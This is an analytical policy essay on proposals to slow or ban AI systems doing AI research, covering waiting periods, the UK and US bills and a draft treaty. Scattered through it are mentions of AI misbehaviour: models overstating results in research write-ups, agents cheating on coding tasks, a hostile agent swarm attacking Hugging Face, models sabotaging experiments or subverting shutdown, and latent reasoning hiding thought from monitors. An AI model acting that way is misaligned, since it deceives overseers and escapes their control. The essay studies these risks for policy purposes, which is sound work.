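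The other is the availability of a substitute. Chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and parents can often avoid an inherited disease by choosing among embryos instead of editing one. AI architectures differ a lot in how easily they can be replaced. A developer that gives up latent reasoning can still let its model write out more of its working, though this costs somewhat more. But a developer that gives up a way to train models with a tenth of the compute has to buy ten times as many chips or settle for a weaker model. Restraint is therefore more plausible for latent reasoning than for efficient training, even though efficient training might do more to give many people access to dangerous capabilities.

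### How common is restraint?

Advocates of slowing AI argue that governments and scientists have given up promising technologies much more often than sceptics think. By one count, states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological "death dust" weapons even though a proposed treaty had failed. The US also gave up nuclear-powered aircraft and, after Vietnam, weather warfare. Restraint probably looks rarer than it was because people remember the weapons that countries built, and the only trace of an unbuilt one is usually in an archive.

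A list of technologies that people gave up is good evidence against the claim that restraint never happens, but it doesn't show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed. Twenty successes would be much less encouraging out of 300 attempts than out of 30. Asilomar has the same problem, since it is famous partly because it went well. It might have gone badly if one laboratory had ignored the moratorium or if the bacteria had been as dangerous as people feared.

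Nuclear aircraft were expensive and worked poorly, so their cancellation is weak evidence that a government could stop something cheap and useful. Many of the abandoned projects also needed years of spending before they could produce anything of value, and often a single ministry could cancel them. AI developers can sell an improved model within months, and no single body controls them all.

A fairer way to count would be to start with public calls to stop a line of research and check how many people stopped. These calls include Berg's 1974 letter, but also the 2023 AI "pause" letter, which no laboratory visibly followed.

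## Should AI systems be allowed to carry out AI research?

The 2023 pause letter was about training powerful models in general. By autumn 2026 the argument had narrowed to the use of AI to develop more capable AI, and members of Congress had proposed banning at least some of it. According to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

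### Three degrees of automation

AI can take part in AI research to different degrees. An assistant writes code or checks results for a researcher who makes all the decisions. An agent can run a whole experiment, from writing the code and launching the training run to monitoring it and reporting the results, but a person still chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. In fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, AI systems also choose the questions. They build more capable successors, which then do the same, without human direction.

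AI systems now routinely assist with AI research, and agents run a growing share of experiments, but no company has reported fully autonomous AI research. Companies also disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and says that Anthropic has not reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, which is already happening. A law against "recursive self-improvement" could therefore forbid coding assistants if Congress used OpenAI's definition, or no existing system if it used Anthropic's.

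### How far automation has gone

OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

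OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate rather than from better agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose that 20% of the tasks were monitoring and 80% were serving code. At the reported rates, agents would succeed 36% of the time. If researchers then delegated equal numbers of each, agents would succeed 52% of the time without getting better at either. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

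OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas in two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with all the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

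Epoch AI tested more directly whether models can invent training techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which models had to find a technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on that method, and they could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

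That is one technique, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, it fits reports from OpenAI's staff that agents are much better at carrying out research than at coming up with ideas.

AI could speed up research without inventing anything, by letting people test more of their own ideas. The size of the speedup depends on how much work is left for people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that compute and hard-to-automate tasks could both hold progress back. If agents did 80% of the work on a new model instantly, and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, the model would take a fifth as long to build, which would be a huge change but not an explosion. For research to go much faster, agents would have to take over tasks such as high-level planning, which OpenAI's researchers still rarely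 gave them in August.

### What nobody reports

Outsiders can check very little about how far AI research has been automated. In October 2026 the think tank RAND published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues. The paper found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also found no systematic reporting by AI laboratories or the main chip vendors on how much research AI has automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

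OpenAI's November figures fill part of this gap, but OpenAI decided what to measure and what to publish. Amodei claims that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build it. He can see Anthropic's internal data and may be right, but a legislator has no good way to confirm his claim.

Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work well across a range of possible paths. A duty to report the three missing measures seems an obvious candidate, since it would be a small burden if automation stalled and badly needed if automation accelerated. OpenAI says the law should require laboratories to track and publish indicators of this kind. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, similarly want the US to take "low-regret" steps now so that it could slow automated research later if the danger proved real.

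The RAND paper also points to a risk that doesn't depend on full autonomy. Research agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so somebody who took control of one could subtly influence future systems. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would not reduce this risk.

### Proposals for a ban

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, called in September for a ban on fully autonomous AI research by AI systems. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports his argument that AI systems shouldn't develop more capable successors by themselves if that could put them beyond meaningful human oversight. In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he compares the problem to nuclear weapons and says society needs time to build the institutions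 and treaties to manage it.

A ban this narrow would disrupt almost no current work, because nobody is doing what it forbids. The leading developers also find it hard to argue against, since Amodei considers full self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised for any company, and OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve it safely. The ban would come early, like the scientists' warning about mirror life, which they issued before anyone could build a mirror organism. The difference is that AI companies make money from every step towards full self-improvement, which the ban would require them to give up.

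The boundary between fully autonomous and human-directed research is also easy to blur. If agents propose 1,000 research decisions a day and one employee approves them all in an eight-hour shift, the employee has about 29 seconds for each. The process isn't fully autonomous, because a human is formally in charge, but nobody could say that a human is directing it. A law that covered this case would have to specify how much people must understand and decide for themselves, which would make it much harder to write than a ban on removing people from the process altogether.

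In late September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a broader plan, the Human Control Over AI Act. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) describes the summary he gave CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties.

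The auditors are probably the most valuable part of the plan. An on-site auditor could find out whether the employee who had 29 seconds for each decision was reading any of the decisions. The condition for ending the ban is less satisfactory, because a moratorium that lasts until an agency grants approval becomes permanent if the agency never has enough staff to grant it.

The Sanders-Casar bill would go further. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes Casar as saying it bans "AI building AI". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above 10²⁵ operations during the bill's pause. That would stop research on those models by people as well as by AI. The House and Senate versions were in committee in November. A British bill would also ban automated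 AI research.

None of these American bills has much chance while Republican leaders oppose binding rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, and Trump said that technology executives would be "policing each other", as Common Dreams reported.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei has proposed a slowdown instead of a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he gave two reasons: AI's growing role in building AI, and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved than the ones in that attack, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the danger from the weak models of the time. He now believes an extra year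 or two of alignment work could greatly reduce that danger.

The September essay proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as an employee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, nobody could use a new frontier model with significantly greater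 capabilities to improve the capabilities of later models.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own models as an experiment. It exempts safety work (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026), so investors don't seem to have expected these measures to cost much.

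A waiting period is attractive because nobody has to decide what counts as autonomous. It keeps a new model out of capability research for a fixed time, whether a person or another AI system would direct the model.

### What a 75-day wait would do

People fear that AI systems allowed to do AI research without restriction would build their successors faster and faster. As a simple illustration, suppose each generation helps to build the next in half the time. If the next four generations take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, the total is 225 days, and even an endless series would finish within 240. No real laboratory could keep halving the time forever, since training takes time and chips however clever the researcher is.

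With a 75-day wait before each generation, the four generations take 225 + 4 × 75 = 525 days. The effect on later generations is larger, because each takes at least 75 days no matter how fast the work becomes. The table gives the results for other waits.

| Wait before each generation | Four generations | Ten generations | Upper limit on generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 days | 240 days | None |
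| 14 days | 281 days | 380 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 465 days | 840 days | 6.1 |
| 75 days | 525 days | 990 days | 4.9 |
| 90 days | 585 days | 1,140 days | 4.1 |

These figures are too favourable to the proposal, because they assume that research stops during each wait. Amodei would restrict only the new model, so the laboratory could continue with the previous one, which in this example works half as fast. The four generations would then take about 353 days instead of 525. The third would be finished before the second's wait ended, and the fourth would take only 38 days, so the 75-day minimum would no longer hold. To preserve the minimum, a law would also have to stop developers from completing a new frontier model within 75 days of the last one.

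The effect is also modest in a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training would cause a delay of only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. These are all medians of very wide ranges.

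Several critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that a self-improvement loop would run for six more generations of Claude before reaching a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days. According to Common Dreams (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Lifland likes the idea of a wait but wants a longer one. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal.

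A two-month delay is still worth something. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so two months is a long time in this industry. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone can act on what examiners find. If they discover on day 50 that a new model sabotages experiments, a waiting period that automatically expires on day 75 doesn't help much. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, and the waiting period needs to be backed by that power.

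### What counts as a new model?

The proposed legal wait would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", while Anthropic's pledge covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Both phrases are loose enough that a developer who didn't want to wait could argue that its model doesn't qualify.

The easiest way to avoid a mandatory wait is to improve a model in small steps. Suppose a law required a wait for any model that scored at least 20% better than its predecessor on some agreed test. A developer could release updates that were each 5% better than the last. None would trigger the wait, but after four of them the model would be 22% better. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had gone through a full wait, so that the fourth update would trigger a new wait. Lifland assumes in his estimates that the wait covers every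 incremental improvement, which he calls generous. The delay would be shorter under a looser rule.

The choice of test also matters, because a model might score about the same as its predecessor on general exams but be much better at AI research, which is the ability that prompted the wait. A test like Epoch AI's would measure that ability more directly, but it is expensive to run, and a developer could keep the score low by giving the model too little time or poor tools.

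Anthropic starts the waiting period at the end of training. Under that rule, a developer could use a half-trained version for research before the wait began, then count the days of ordinary pre-release testing towards it. If a system keeps learning after release, its training has no end to count from. A developer could also get a more capable AI researcher without a new model, by giving an old one better software or letting it reason for longer.

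A rule about what AI systems may do would avoid some of these problems. Lifland favours caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, which would apply however they labelled their models.

### The exemption for safety work

Safety research could reasonably be exempt, because the point of slowing down is to let safety catch up, and the newest model may be the best tool for safety research. But a lot of research improves both safety and capability. If the new model works out why agents cheat on programming tasks and corrects the training that caused it, the next model will be more honest and probably also better at programming.

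The exemption could cover a lot of work even if nobody abused it. At OpenAI, documented effort on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers moved into that work.

A narrower exemption could allow people to use the new model to test, monitor and study existing systems, including itself, but not to change how developers train the next one. This would be easier to check, but it would rule out some of the most useful safety research, because much of alignment consists of finding better ways to train models.

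Embedded evaluators are the natural candidates to check what the new model was doing. The blogger thezvi supports them but says that companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see the new model's research tasks has to rely on the company to say which of them are safety work. Thezvi also points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping another as its own policy.

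### Would it protect the leading companies?

Some opponents reject any limit on self-improvement, mainly because of who would control it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says that Amodei thinks hard about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to let those companies shape regulation and shut everyone else out, Freedom Bunker reports.

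That objection is stronger against licences, audits and Khanna's requirement for extensive liability insurance than against the wait itself. If complying cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $100 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with $100 million to spend would lose a fifth of it. The wait usually reduces the leaders' advantage, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. The exception is a start-up whose new architecture suddenly puts it in front. If it had money for one year, it couldn't use its best model for research for about a fifth of that time.

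In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a different complaint about Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the company was using its own best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Howard wants to open self-improvement to as many people as possible and doesn't want anyone to slow it. But he thinks a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should first stop using that model for its own frontier research.

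The 14-day wait is a small concession to Howard's last point. But the pledge binds only Anthropic, so if Anthropic released a model during those 14 days, a rival could use it for research while Anthropic's own staff still could not. A legally required wait would have to apply to customers as well, and the developer would then need to monitor their use of the model or delay its release.

Whether Howard's alternative is better depends on which of two dangers is greater. Wide access to AI researchers protects against one company or government gaining overwhelming power, but it also gives more people the means to build a badly controlled system, which might do enormous damage on its own. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for the second danger than for the first.

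Anthropic's lobbying also gives people reason to doubt that it wants strict rules. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that he agreed with much of Amodei's second essay, but that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

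## What criteria could a law use to restrict a line of research?

A British bill, a draft treaty and an American bill would all restrict AI research directly, but by different criteria. The British bill would let ministers name scientific goals that nobody may pursue. The treaty would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance with the treaty harder to verify. The American bill's restrictions would depend on what a system can do and how much compute its developer used to train it.

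### Britain: goals that ministers can forbid

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition in the version Sobel introduced, which differs only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". Both versions also restrict precursors to superintelligence and require the government to seek a global ban. Smaller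 details of the draft may have changed before September.

Section 5 of the draft covers "precursor skills", abilities that suggest a system is nearing superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four of them: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction.

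Section 6 matters more for a new architecture. It covers "precursor accelerants", which are technological or scientific objectives that, if achieved, would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Ministers would have to name automated AI research as an accelerant. They could add others with Parliament's approval, and much more efficient training would be an obvious candidate.

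Section 14 makes it a crime to intentionally work on an accelerant. Section 7 makes it a crime to develop superintelligence, or help develop it, intentionally or recklessly. Helping includes any work on an accelerant and any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. People accused of doing this intentionally can't defend themselves by arguing that they meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary code or were mainly researching something else. So a security company that trained an agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, could be committing a serious crime.

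Under section 8, people are reckless if their work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence and a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead. Courts would presume that the risk was substantial if the work materially improved a precursor skill. That presumption would apply to almost every new frontier model. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament the day before Sobel introduced the bill that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase each year. Whether a developer had committed a crime would therefore depend almost entirely on what a court thought a reasonable developer would do.

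Section 13 would require ministers to set precautions for anyone developing AI systems, such as filtering training data and not rewarding a model for using precursor skills. Before making these rules, ministers would have to lay a "precautionary assessment" before Parliament. The assessment would describe the threats, explain how each precaution reduces them, and give evidence or reasoning that the precautions are adequate but go no further than necessary. Ministers would have to review it at least every six months.

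This threat assessment is the best idea in the draft, but ministers would have to publish one only for the precautions. They could add an accelerant without one, even though working on an accelerant carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and ignoring a precaution carries only a fine. The draft therefore requires the most evidence for its mildest restriction. Requiring the same assessment for each new accelerant would easily fix this.

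A company that worked on an accelerant could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Courts would also have to confiscate the relevant weights, code and research records, and usually destroy them. Ministers would set the fine for ignoring a precaution. The draft mistakenly attaches this fine to a subsection that imposes a duty on the minister, an error that would presumably be corrected before the bill became law.

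The government declined to support the bill, saying it wasn't the "right approach", but left room for narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that officials were considering whether they needed further targeted measures, and that any such measures would have to be proportionate. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back the ban anyway (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was scheduled for its second reading on 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

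### The draft treaty: research that would undermine a compute limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, starts with limits on compute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The agreement would also prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site.

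Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They give three reasons for doing it here:

- Ordinary progress would slowly defeat the limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a job that takes 16 H100s today would take little more than half of one in three years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.
- A sudden advance could defeat them with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once.
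- A successful paradigm outside deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models, would probably need far less compute, so the limits might not affect it at all.

The research rules in Article VIII target work that advances AI towards superintelligence and work that makes the agreement harder to verify. The office that classifies this research as controlled or prohibited would also decide borderline cases. An Executive Council, initially just the US and China, would govern the agreement as a whole.

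The agreement would exempt safe work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars. But inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, perhaps from a published list, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of restricted research. It isn't obvious which rule should apply when somebody invents a new method for an exempt application.

### The American bill: a ban and a pause

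Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Once the pause ended, companies would need government authorisation to develop the most advanced models and approval to deploy them.

Every year, the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the pause's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Standard reports that the pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry.

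Any law on superintelligence has to define the word for itself. The day before Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He also said that official documents would now use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill has some support inside AI companies, including from a safety researcher at OpenAI.

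### Would the ban apply to models already on sale?

The sponsors' first definition of superintelligence probably would have covered some existing AI systems. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). A prosecutor could have cited his statement as evidence that the model met the definition.

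The bill they introduced three weeks later defines superintelligence more narrowly. A system must now exceed human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The definition no longer covers a system that only matches people, or one that exceeds them at a broad range of tasks but not in most domains.

The new definition still leaves open which humans a court should use for comparison. Suppose experts divide mental work into ten domains, and a model beats the average adult in eight of them but beats a good specialist in only two. The model is superintelligent only if the court compares it with the average adult. The best models on sale in late 2026 could plausibly exceed the average adult in most domains. They don't yet seem to exceed specialists in most domains, since OpenAI's agents failed more than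 half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

The second part of the definition covers any system with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". Nobody can test for such capabilities directly. A developer would have to argue from the system's performance on smaller tasks, such as breaking into networks, and experts would disagree about what those results implied.

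I think the revised ban would probably leave current models alone if courts compared them with specialists, but that is an uncertain basis for a law with 20-year sentences. Naming the tests and the comparison group would help. The sponsors' first announcement also included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), but even a fairly weak model might do that in a badly designed test.

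Under the pause, models already on sale could stay on the market, but nobody could modify or fine-tune those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A pause on new capabilities should still allow repairs, but a developer could retrain one of these models to resist a new jailbreak only if a safety exception applied.

### Four projects under three drafts

These invented projects show how much depends on the choice of trigger:

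- A group of hospitals trains a model that reads scans ten times faster than existing ones. It uses a new form of attention for images, and the training takes 2 × 10²² operations.
- A university laboratory trains a small latent-reasoning prototype on eight H100s for a week, which takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations.
- A company builds an agent from a model it already sells. The agent designs small training runs, launches them and decides what to try next, while an employee approves its budget every Monday.
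- A start-up develops a way to split one training run across computers in hundreds of places, connected by the ordinary internet. So far it has tested the method on 32 chips at four sites.

| Project | UK draft | Draft treaty | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital scan model | Legal, perhaps with light precautions | Needs approval, and the new method may be a problem | Legal |
| Latent-reasoning prototype | Legal unless ministers name the goal | Probably restricted | Legal |
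| Agent that designs training runs | Serious crime | Restricted | Probably restricted, but the wording is unclear |
| Training across scattered computers | Legal unless ministers name the goal | Restricted | Method legal, very large runs not |

The treaty could easily restrict too much in the case of the hospital model. Reading scans is a specific application, so the exemption should apply, but the new form of attention might also improve general models. The office would approve the project if it looked at the product, but might not if it looked at the method. It could perhaps let the hospitals use the method but forbid them to publish it. The American bill would not restrict this project, but the pause would have stopped the hospitals if they had fine-tuned a large general model instead of training their own.

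All three drafts handle the latent-reasoning prototype badly. Its main danger is that people can't read its reasoning, but the UK test covers only whether an objective makes superintelligence more likely or feasible. Ministers who wanted to name latent reasoning would have to argue that it adds a lot of capability, which may not be true. If they did name it, a doctoral student could face the same maximum sentence as the head of a large AI company, because section 14 has no minimum scale. The American bill would not apply to the prototype until somebody built a version above 10²⁵ operations. The treaty would probably cover it, but could also apply to safety researchers who built it to learn how to monitor such models.

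The UK draft has the most precise rule for the agent. Automated AI research counts as an accelerant if the AI system materially influences the research agenda, designs or methods and no person has approved them before each material stage. Approving a budget on Mondays doesn't meet that requirement. But the company might escape the ban by having an employee approve every stage without reading much. Section 5 rules out "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when courts assess precursor skills, and section 6 should use the same words.

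The treaty's compute limits would barely affect the agent, because its model has already finished training, so the treaty would have to rely on its research rules. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, since governments would otherwise have to control the use of models too. Agents were not yet doing most research by late 2026, but the assumption that governments would stop before that point already looks less safe than it did a year earlier.

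Casar says the American bill would stop AI from developing new AI "instead of humans". But companies could argue for years about whether an AI agent is working "instead of humans" if a human controls its budget, and whether adding software around a model counts as modifying it.

The scattered training method is the clearest case for restricting research that adds no capability by itself. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A site with the permitted 16 chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. If 500 such sites worked together without losing any speed, they would reach that limit in less than four days and the American threshold of 10²⁵ in about five weeks. Even if slow connections halved their speed, they would pass the treaty's limit in just over a week. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the 8,000 chips would cost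 about $250 million, which a large company or a government could afford.

The treaty targets this kind of research because it would make the chip limits much harder to verify. The American bill would ban the largest training runs but allow the research that would help people hide them. British ministers could reasonably name scattered training as an accelerant, but it would be legal until they did. A ban could also prevent hospitals from using similar methods to train a model together without sharing patient records.

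### Choosing the criteria

A regulator could use at least seven criteria. The first is the size and generality of the expected gain, because a design that makes AI better at almost everything spreads any danger much further than one that only makes it better at reading scans. A law could ignore gains worth less than, say, six months of ordinary progress. But small tests predict gains poorly, and several modest improvements can add up to a large one. Developers also may not know how general a method is. The hospitals' form of attention, for example, might work just as well on text.

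An architecture's effect on oversight should be a separate criterion. Before anyone trains an architecture at scale, a regulator can estimate how much of its reasoning could be hidden, which is much easier than predicting its capabilities. This criterion would cover the latent-reasoning prototype without affecting a more efficient model whose reasoning people can still read. Critics can reply that written reasoning is already becoming less reliable, and that a strict rule might protect this method of monitoring while making it harder to develop a better one. A rule that required equally good monitoring, rather than written reasoning in particular, would make more sense.

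Reversibility is a reason to be stricter about publishing a method than about testing it, since a laboratory can delete a prototype but can't take back a published method. This criterion is weakened by the fact that almost all published research is irreversible, including research that saves lives. Unpublished research can't be fully undone either, since researchers remember what they did even if a court destroys their records under the UK draft. Irreversibility should therefore count heavily only when the possible harm is large.

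If a safer alternative exists, as it does for latent reasoning, society gives up less by restricting the dangerous method. A regulator could ask the developer to show why existing methods are inadequate, because the developer knows more about the options. However, established companies could exploit this rule by claiming that their own products are the safer alternative to a start-up's invention. The regulator would also need to compare costs.

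Another criterion is whether a government can separate dangerous research from useful research. The treaty's exemption for specific applications depends on this distinction, and it would let most medical AI continue. But the most powerful methods are often the hardest to separate. A much cheaper way to train models, for example, would help both hospitals and people building cyber weapons. If a regulator restricted only the research it could separate, it would exempt many of the cases that worry people most. Separability is therefore more useful for deciding what form a restriction should take than whether one is necessary. A government might, for example, let hospitals train across several sites but cap the total compute.

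A law could also set a standard of evidence. The UK draft's precautionary assessment is a good model because outside scientists could check the reasoning and point out precautions that go further than the threat requires. The strongest objection is that good evidence about a new architecture may arrive only after someone has trained it at scale. Requiring stronger evidence for stricter restrictions would help. A plausible mechanism for harm might justify a duty to report, while a ban on small experiments would need experimental results that an independent group had reproduced. This rule would still sometimes let a dangerous project through, which is a serious drawback if the harm could be catastrophic.

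The last criterion is an end date or a review. Methods change so quickly that a restriction written for one architecture could be pointless two years later, and officials have little incentive to remove it. With a fixed end date, they would have to justify renewing it. But developers can stockpile chips while they wait for a short moratorium to end. The treaty would avoid this by keeping its restrictions until conditions improved. The suggested conditions include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, and agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence. That could take decades, and people who expect to lose from lifting the restrictions could always say that experts don't agree yet.

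The length of the American pause depends on how soon the new department has staff and rules, neither of which shows that AI has become safer. Like Khanna's moratorium, the pause could drag on if the department stayed short of staff. A president who disliked it could also end it early by hiring quickly and approving weak rules. A better design might combine an expiry date with a condition for renewal. For example, a restriction could expire after 18 months unless the regulator published new evidence and the legislature voted to renew it.

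Apart from the end date, these are all possible tests for whether to restrict a project, and a law must also say how many of them a project has to meet. Suppose that 30% of projects meet each of the six tests and that the tests are independent. The law would restrict 88% of projects if meeting any one test were enough, but fewer than one in a thousand if a project had to meet all six. Real tests overlap, so the gap would be smaller, but still large. The American policy on dangerous pathogen research falls between these extremes, since it requires both a listed outcome and serious consequences for society.

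The four projects show that a law would be too broad if meeting any one of the six tests were enough to restrict research, since the hospital model could then be restricted just because nobody could recall its method after publication. Requiring all six would be too narrow, because the scattered training method would go unrestricted on the grounds that hospitals have a good use for it. A workable law could require published evidence of a route to serious harm, together with either a large general gain or a serious loss of oversight. It could then use the other tests to choose the mildest restriction that would work. "Oversight" would have to include a government's ability to find large training runs, or the law would still not cover the scattered training method.

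## Could a restriction on AI research be enforced?

A restriction on research works only if officials can find out when somebody breaks it. Large training runs use so many chips that inspectors have a good chance of finding them, but developing the methods behind those runs can take very little hardware.

### How little hardware a new method needs

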